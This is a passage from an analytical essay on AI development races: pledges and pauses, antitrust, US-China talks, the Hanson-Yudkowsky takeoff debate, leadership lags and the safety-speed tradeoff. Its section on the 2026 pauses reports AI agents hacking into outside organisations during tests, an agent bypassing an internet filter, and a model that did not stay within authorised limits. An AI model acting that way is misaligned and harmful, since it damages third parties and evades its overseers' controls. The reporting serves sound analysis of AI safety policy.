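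Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that pledge for cases in which it has no significant lead over competitors. What remains of the pledge applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and OpenAI's promise applies when OpenAI is clearly behind, so neither covers a close race. In the 2013 model, a close race is the most dangerous kind if teams know each other's abilities.

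### Asking for a speed limit

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) summarised it as a call for the industry to deliberately slow the development of AI's abilities until research on safety and alignment could catch up. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing. In their model, pacing can last if each firm soon learns what the others are doing.

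Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to move more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would give subscribers less for their money. Their lead lawyer also said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements.

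Antitrust law is a real obstacle to cooperation between AI companies, although agreeing with an essay on social media looks like thin evidence of an illegal pact. Tomasik described the problem in general terms in 2013, noting that competition prevails over cooperation in most markets partly because governments pass antitrust laws to protect customers. Amodei anticipated the difficulty in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting. Without a waiver, though, the companies may avoid the detailed exchanges about unreleased systems that would let them check on each other.

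Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller research projects. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. He mainly argued that voluntary steps are not enough, so federal law should require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside each company. Ya Libnan reports that he also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one.

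A law has an advantage over a pledge if it makes every competitor wait, because nobody falls behind. But an American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory. If each 90-day pause only caused delay, an American lead of nine months over a foreign rival would disappear after three generations of models. Shulman described this problem of competing jurisdictions in 2009. The pauses would still be worthwhile if the extra time removed a serious danger or if China adopted a similar rule.

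Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and each company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. According to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their recent decisions to hold back models that did not meet their safety standards.

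David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of audits, while firms that make many small custom models could not. This is a fair objection to a law that covers everyone, but legislators could exempt models below a certain size. Advocates of AI safety answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download and alter them, so an exemption could leave some dangerous models unregulated.

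The results so far are small. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China would hold talks by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstanding.

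Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. He also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports.

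The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop a false alarm from becoming a war, and it would help reduce the rumours and guesses that make an uncertain race more dangerous. But it works only if each side chooses to report its own accidents, and it does not limit how fast either side develops AI. The military agreement is hard to check from outside, because an observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Neither government has announced that it will let the other inspect its laboratories or data centres.

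## Can one developer get far enough ahead?

Treaties, mergers and promises to stand down matter most when rivals stay close in capability. If one developer can get far ahead within weeks, agreements among the others hardly matter. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias through November and December 2008 about whether this could happen.

### UberTool and the mouse

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers make tools that help them make better tools. They keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve each other quickly, but that these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world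 economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was going years before almost anyone else, and his team used its own inventions. But the team displaced nobody, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

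Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the part that mattered, the designer's own brain. Suppose an engineer spends a tenth of her time editing documents, and the mouse doubles her editing speed. She finishes her work about 5% sooner, and even a perfect mouse could save only another 5%, because she still thinks with the same brain. An AI that redesigns AI improves the designer itself, a property Yudkowsky called recursivity. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it, and did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

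They agreed much more about what makes a lead large or small. Hanson listed about fifteen factors. Leads grow if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink if firms buy inputs from each other, if information leaks, or if everyone works to the same standards. Extra competitors narrow the gap between the best and the second best, but widen the gap between the best and the average.

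Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others, including that many developers can use the same design but only one can use a particular computer.

### Species, farms and games

Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from history. Hanson granted that some innovations had produced extreme winners. Our form of life, for example, seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. But the winners from farming and industry got much less far ahead. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought boded well for the next big change.

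Yudkowsky thought farming was too small a change to be a good guide to AI, and preferred to compare AI with the appearance of brains. An animal cannot copy another species' brain the way a farmer can copy his neighbour's plough, and he expected AIs with different designs to have similar trouble using each other's improvements. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as software makers often do.

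Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed on what intelligence consists of. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules. It helped him win a national war-game tournament, but its self-improvement stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. An engineer who understands forces, for instance, can reject a hundred bad bridge designs without building any of them. Hanson sided with Lenat, who concluded that a mind needs an enormous stock of everyday knowledge and spent decades entering it into a system called Cyc.

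Chess provides evidence for both views. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twelve years later, a program on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better software made up for a ten-thousandfold difference in speed, which fits the view that insight drives progress. But the improvement took twelve years and came from many competing programmers, which is closer to Hanson's account.

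In his later paper on returns, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 game in which Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. A crowd of ordinary minds may therefore be a poor substitute for one excellent mind, which weakens Hanson's point about large communities. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because players voting on a single move cannot divide the work as engineers building a computer do.

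In October 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, since a simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that a machine able to do most jobs might still need many tools. DeepMind had published its method, and by May 2018 researchers at Facebook had released an open version that beat four leading professionals in all fourteen games, so DeepMind's lead over the public lasted about seven months.

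Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his position much. Hanson conceded that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, though he could not think of one that did so by improving its own tools. Yudkowsky still thought a very fast takeoff was likely, but by 2013 he was calling the returns to self-improvement an open problem. Today's language models depend on human text far more than he expected, but they fit his view in one respect, because a fairly simple general method produces them.

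### Lag and takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the lag between a leader and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff. To estimate the lag, he tabulated strategically important technology races of the twentieth century. The lags varied, as the dates of some well-known races show.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
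| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of these lags depends on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a cruder design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable weapon until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Yuri Gagarin. These were also races between states to build large hardware, and a rival can copy software much faster than a missile.

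Bostrom expected better surveillance and communications to shorten such lags but not eliminate them. Some projects would still have better staff or better luck, and a team that had chosen the wrong approach might need many months to switch. If the takeoff lasted only days, probably no two projects would go through it at once, while several would if it lasted decades. He thought a takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

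Suppose capability doubles ten times during the takeoff, growing about a thousandfold. Suppose also that the rival starts six months after the leader and moves at the same steady pace.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's greatest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | Almost six months from starting | About 1,000 times |
| Six months | Just starting | About 1,000 times |
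| Ten years | 95% of the way through | About 1.4 times |

In the three-day case, the leader keeps its whole advantage for nearly six months. In the six-month case, the advantage starts to shrink as soon as it reaches its peak, so the leader has to act quickly or lose it. In the ten-year case, the leader has a better product, but nothing that would let it dominate anyone.

Leaks matter most in a six-month takeoff, where the advantage falls from a thousandfold to about tenfold if spies, published papers and departing employees cut the rival's lag to two months. The same leaks don't change the advantage in a three-day takeoff, and in a ten-year one they only reduce it from 41% to 12%. Hanson's list of factors is therefore of little use if the takeoff is fast enough.

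A long takeoff is only safe from this if the pace is steady. If the first doubling in a ten-year takeoff takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, most of the growth comes at the very end, and a leader six months ahead finishes with about fifty times its rival's capability. Whether one developer can get far enough ahead therefore also depends on whether AI progress speeds itself up.

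Economic growth could also turn a small lead into a lasting one. RAND has modelled two rival economies in which gaps in the quality of AI, how widely it is used and the supply of hardware reinforce each other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two rival blocs and concludes that the leader may not need the best AI if it deploys AI and builds infrastructure faster than its rival. That model leaves out third countries and alliances, which might help a bloc that has fallen behind.

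Opinions about the length of the takeoff fell along a range rather than into two neat camps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made him the leading advocate of gradual change in place of Hanson. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled in four years before it first doubled in one. Even that would be far faster growth than the world has ever seen, and he put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

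### How long leaders stay ahead now

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of seventeen models to lead between then and June 2026. Each of the seventeen led for less than a hundred days, with a median of about seven weeks.

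These figures are weaker evidence for Hanson than they seem, because they count models rather than companies, so a company that overtakes itself counts as a change of leader. Counted by company, the lead lasted much longer than seven weeks. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI held first place from 7 August 2025 until June 2026, except for the 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

The lead was still small. From August 2025 to April 2026 the top score rose from 150.0 to 161.3, about 16 points a year. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, it was 5 points ahead of any other company's best released model, or about four months of progress at that pace. Anthropic closed nearly all of the gap in seven weeks with Claude Fable 5. In June ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked Claude Fable 5 first, by 161 points to 160, but Epoch's page on leads has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty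 in each score is more than ten points wide, so it is unclear which model was better.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models. That figure counts an open model as caught up when its score is too close to the closed model's to tell apart. The lag was six months if the open model had to score higher.

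That may understate the lag, partly because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares seventeen benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Newer results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also suggest a longer lag. In September 2026 open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

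A follower this far behind can still do harm. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet been sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to stop every rival would have to defend itself against such models as well as outperform them.

All these figures cover models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, so a large lead could exist without showing up on any index. In April 2026, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with no score in Epoch's table, and reported that its staff were already using it for research.

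### Does AI research feed itself?

A lead of a few months matters much more if AI progress starts to accelerate under its own power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI capabilities would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it depends on three links:

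1. More research effort produces better algorithms. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficient algorithms.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable AI. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort, by an amount nobody has measured properly.

The loop sustains itself if each point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, because 0.065 times 15% is about 1%, the amount the loop started with.

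The estimate of the third link compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point over the 16 points. At that rate, a 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI speeds up research, but continued progress needs a steady supply of new researchers and chips.

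Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort was still only tripling, the first link would be twice as strong and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the current level. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold.

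They also expect the third link to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared decisions made by its models and its human researchers at particular points in a project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs by a factor of ten reduces the total to 55% of the original, and eliminating them would reduce it only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI is likely to accelerate first at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A company could then be far ahead at improving its algorithms but not at running a factory or an army.

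Leaked methods may also help followers less than Hanson expected. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. At those rates, a rival with few chips that copied every method would have algorithms about 3.4 times better after three years, while the leader's would be nearly 16 times better. If that pattern continues, a company with far more chips than its rivals could publish all its methods and still pull ahead.

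### What would settle it

None of these measurements refutes either man's view, because they all come from before any takeoff. Hanson expected leads to be small and stay small. Yudkowsky's argument didn't require large leads before takeoff. In his example of two nearly level projects, the winner was only hours ahead when it struck. He would expect the leader to pull away suddenly after passing some point that nobody has yet reached.

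As AI does more of the research, the most useful thing to watch is how many months the leading company is ahead of its nearest rival, counting unreleased models. If the lead stays at a few months while AI takes over most of the work, Hanson's view becomes much more likely. If the lead keeps growing, and the leader's larger supply of chips cannot explain why, Yudkowsky's view becomes much more likely. Nobody outside the companies has these figures.

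Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish some of the missing data, such as how much of their research budget they spend on running AI and how much of their technical progress comes from it. The best test of the third link would be a randomised trial in which some researchers get a new model while others keep the old one. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

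Regular reports of this kind would give months of warning in a takeoff that lasted years, but even a monthly report would probably arrive after a three-day takeoff was over.

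## Does taking care slow a developer down?

The safety-speed tradeoff is the assumption that effort put into safety makes a developer slower or less likely to finish first. Most writers on AI races before 2019 accepted it, but few gave evidence for it. The assumption matters because a race makes developers careless only if precautions slow them down or make them less capable. Even a lead of a few months doesn't help safety unless the leader uses it to take precautions.

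### An assumption inside the score

In their 2013 race model, Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its capability, so each unit of safety reduces the team's progress by one unit. They do not argue for the subtraction, and when they write that each team has a reason to finish first, "by skimping on safety precautions if need be", they already assume that skimping makes a team faster.

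Informal writing made the same assumption. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected comments on the Asilomar principle against corner-cutting. Elon Musk had said that a company has to race or its competitors "will crush you". The psychologist Joshua Greene thought people cut corners when they expect a private gain from a public harm. John Havens, an executive director at the engineers' association IEEE, doubted that cutting corners gained a company much. He said that a company that skips safety standards is "also cutting innovation", because working through them shows it what its users need, but he gave no figures either.

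Bostrom came closer to an argument when he pointed out that some ways of controlling an AI slow it down or need extra computing power. That is a reason to expect a tradeoff, but only for some precautions.

The assumption that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit matters less than it seems to. If a unit of safety reduced progress by only half a unit, the results would be the same as if the ceiling on capability, µ, were twice as high. The model can therefore represent safety that slows a team only a little, but not safety that helps a team win.

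The score also contains other assumptions:

- Each team chooses its own level of safety.
- Safety costs every team the same.
- One team's safety discoveries do not help its rivals.
- Customers, courts and regulators do not reward safety.
- Only the winner's safety affects the outcome.

Commenters on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, noticed some of the gaps. One objected that a laboratory's safety effort may change during the race, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe their own work could be catastrophic. Another suggested that a team needs some safety for its system to work at all, since a program that lets in useless or hostile software will not get much done.

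Teams also can't choose a level of safety if they can't measure it. Suppose two equally able laboratories each skip the tests they think unnecessary. The one that underestimates the danger more will skip more tests and finish first, even if both want a safe system.

Differences in how much safety slows each developer can also make matters worse. Suppose a leader has capability 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. In the 2013 model the leader then chooses safety 0.6. If only the runner-up discovers how to halve the slowdown from safety, it can overtake with a safer system than before, so it is more tempted to do so. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. The runner-up could then match the leader's score with safety 0.2, but that is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. If the leader also gets the method, it can take every precaution and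 still stay in front. This is a point in favour of Bostrom's view that developers should be open about safety techniques.

The last assumption on the list fails when a trailing team can cause a disaster before anyone has won, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A leading state may then deploy sooner than it would like, to end the race before its rival does something more dangerous.

### What customers, courts and regulators pay for

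Drug companies compete to reach the market first, but this has not ruined the safety of medicines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that this is because regulators, liability law and customers make drug companies pay for most of their failures, so the lowest level of safety a company can get away with is fairly high.

AI companies face the same pressures, but Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected them to be weaker. A buyer cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the company can't either. Many of the people an AI system harms never bought it, such as a defendant whom a biased program rates as dangerous. Regulators mostly lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

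A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose one worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removes the danger would be well worth it for society, but the company would spend more on it than it could expect to save.

Customers do not always want safety even when they understand it. When Ford sold seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, only about 2% of its buyers paid for them.

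Askell and colleagues also gave a better argument for the tradeoff than the earlier writers had. A company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Suppose a month of testing would save it $30 million in recalls and lawsuits. If a month's delay costs $20 million, the company runs the tests. If a close rival raises the cost of delay to $50 million, the company skips them, even though they would still save $30 million. The argument holds even if precautions speed up development somewhat, as long as spending the money elsewhere would speed it up more. A safe product in a competitive industry is therefore no evidence that racing is harmless, since the company would have taken the profitable precautions anyway.

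That argument holds only if developers gain by being early, which Askell and colleagues did not take for granted. They noted that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research and wait until the regulations are clear. They presented their analysis as covering the more pessimistic cases, in which coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. It also covers races without a finish line, where companies keep hurrying to stay ahead.

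### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked when a regulator should force developers to be careful. In their model, taking care reduces a team's earnings in every round of the race. A careless team avoids this loss and moves faster by a factor s, but a setback may wipe out its earnings. An inspector may also discover its carelessness in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. The teams play in pairs and copy strategies that do well.

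In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, and two careful teams would earn 50 each. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so two careless teams that avoided a setback would earn 75 each. A careless team facing a careful one would take the whole prize, worth 150, and leave its rival almost nothing. The table shows the careless teams' earnings multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback.

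| Risk of a setback | Each of two careful teams | Each of two careless teams | A careless team with a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 50% risk, both teams would prefer that both be careful, but each gains by being careless, so a regulator can help. At 90%, a careless team gains nothing against a careful one, and teams in the model learn to be careful without a regulator. At 20%, both teams earn more by hurrying, and a safety rule would cost them money. With this speed advantage, the middle zone, where a regulator can help, runs from a 33% risk to a 78% risk. In general, the zone's limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is a careless team's speed advantage. Adding more teams widens the zone, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team that wins.

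The finding that regulation can do harm depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure the average earnings of the racing teams. They also tried a version in which setbacks are shared, but only among the teams, and the limits in short races stayed the same. Someone who would bear part of a disaster and get none of the prize would judge a 20% chance of disaster very differently.

In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and inspections matter more than speed. Suppose the risk of a setback is 10% and inspectors catch a careless team in half of all rounds. With the other values that Han and colleagues mostly use, two careless teams would earn about 1.35 each per round and two careful ones about 1 each. Careful teams still prevail in the model, because a careful team takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival. Han and colleagues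 therefore suggest encouraging more risk in such cases, partly by inspecting less, though again they count only the teams' gains.

The paper advises regulators to find out first whether the goal is near or far. Forecasters have disagreed about that for decades, so this advice is hard to follow. The model also assumes how much care slows a team down, so it can show how teams would respond to a tradeoff between care and speed but not how large the real tradeoff is.

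### Better safeguards, more danger

Making safety easier to achieve always lowers the risk in the 2013 game if every team benefits equally, because every team has to build the strongest AI it can. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe let rivals wait or use a weaker, better-understood version of a technology. Safety research then makes each use of the strong version less dangerous, but it also leads rivals to use that version when they would otherwise have held back, an effect they call risk compensation.

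A company choosing between products can face the same temptation. Suppose winning the market is worth 100 to it and a disaster would cost it 150.

| What it releases | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak version | 40% | 2% | 37 |
| Strong version without safeguards | 60% | 20% | 30 |
| Strong version, safeguards take six months | 45% | 10% | 30 |
| Strong version, safeguards take a week | 59% | 10% | 44 |

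While the safeguards take six months to install, the company releases the weak version, which has a 2% chance of causing disaster. When researchers find a way to install them in a week, it releases the strong version, and the chance rises to 10%. The company is better off, but everyone else is in more danger. A safeguard that cut the strong version's risk below 2% would have made everyone safer.

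Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same pattern between states. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its technology while one of them is ahead if each use of the strongest version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the leader uses a weaker version and the trailing state waits. Below 17%, both use the strongest version they have at every stage. Research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads both states to use their strongest versions when they would otherwise have held back. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might do worse.

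The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would use their strongest technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing modest improvements until they can make a technology much safer, or work on safer versions of weaker technologies that states could use instead. Their example is autonomous weapons. Armies have been slow to field them partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial fix might remove that fear while the weapons were still dangerous.

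This result is a reason to check how people will respond to safety improvements, but a poor reason to stop making them. It applies only when decision-makers know the risks fairly well and hold back because of them. If a government badly underestimates a danger and would deploy the technology anyway, every reduction in the danger helps.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019), commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief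 executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

The crash is good evidence that competition can lead engineers to drop a precaution, but weaker evidence that taking care slows development. Leaving the brake on would have made Uber's rides less smooth, and turning it off did not obviously bring a finished car any closer. Some of the pressure came from inside the company, and nobody can tell from one case how much of it would have remained without rivals. Federal investigators put much of the blame on the car's human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and on Uber's weak safety culture.

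Uber then stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving unit. It probably lost far more time because of the missing brake than it had saved by leaving it out. This does not prove that cutting corners is bad business in general, because the public hears about gambles that end in a death and seldom about those that succeed.

Weapons provide clearer cases of a direct tradeoff. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe how President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him, although he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. They also cite the more than 15,000 people who died in aviation accidents on American soil as the United States rushed new aircraft into service during the Second World War. The United States rushed even though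 it bore most of the harm from those accidents.

Autonomous weapons create a similar choice, because a person who approves each shot needs time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to hand such decisions to machines only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Better engineering can't remove this delay, because the time a person takes to decide is part of the precaution.

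### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed several projects in 2026, citing safety. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

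The next interruption was more open-ended. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI announced a broad pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

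Anthropic's models had meanwhile broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei said the company's later six-week training delay did not follow such an incident. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

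Epoch AI's index gives a rough upper limit on how far such delays could set a company back. At the index's recent rate of increase, a company that made no progress at all during a pause would fall about 0.6 points behind in two weeks and about 1.8 in six. Public tests would hardly show a gap that size, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Six weeks matters more commercially, because a new model often takes the top place within two months, so a careful company could lose first place even if its models were only slightly less capable.

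These cases are weak evidence of how much taking care slows a developer down. Most of the pauses followed a failure, so the delays were partly due to earlier carelessness. If OpenAI had contained its agents better in July, it might have lost less time in August. The companies also chose when to stop and what to keep running, and several of them slowed down within a few months of each other, so each lost less ground by waiting. And a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger, so a company with no rivals and no interest in safety might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra too. The pauses do show that leading companies can stop for weeks in a close race without dropping out of it.

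### What particular safeguards have cost

Researchers have measured how much computing power some individual safeguards use and how many ordinary requests they refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous requests, such as help with chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7% more computing power, so a company whose chips were all busy could answer about 19% fewer questions. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that used about a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler filter design and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Further work on a safeguard can therefore quickly reduce the burden it places on a developer.

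Safety work has also improved products. OpenAI trained versions of its language model GPT-3 on human judgements, using the technique that later led to ChatGPT. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original with 175 billion. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues estimated that this training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original model. Scores on some standard tests fell, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by changing the method.

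Havens was right about this case, but it is a poor guide to precautions in general. Companies would adopt a safeguard that sells the product even if they didn't care about safety, so the tradeoff applies only to the other safeguards. The filters are partly among these, because they cost money and most customers never notice them. They also guard against misuse, whereas the 2013 model is about an AI that goes wrong when its makers turn it on. Nobody has measured the cost of preventing that in a system more capable than its makers, because nobody yet knows which precautions would work.

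## Where competition stood in the risk classifications written before 2019

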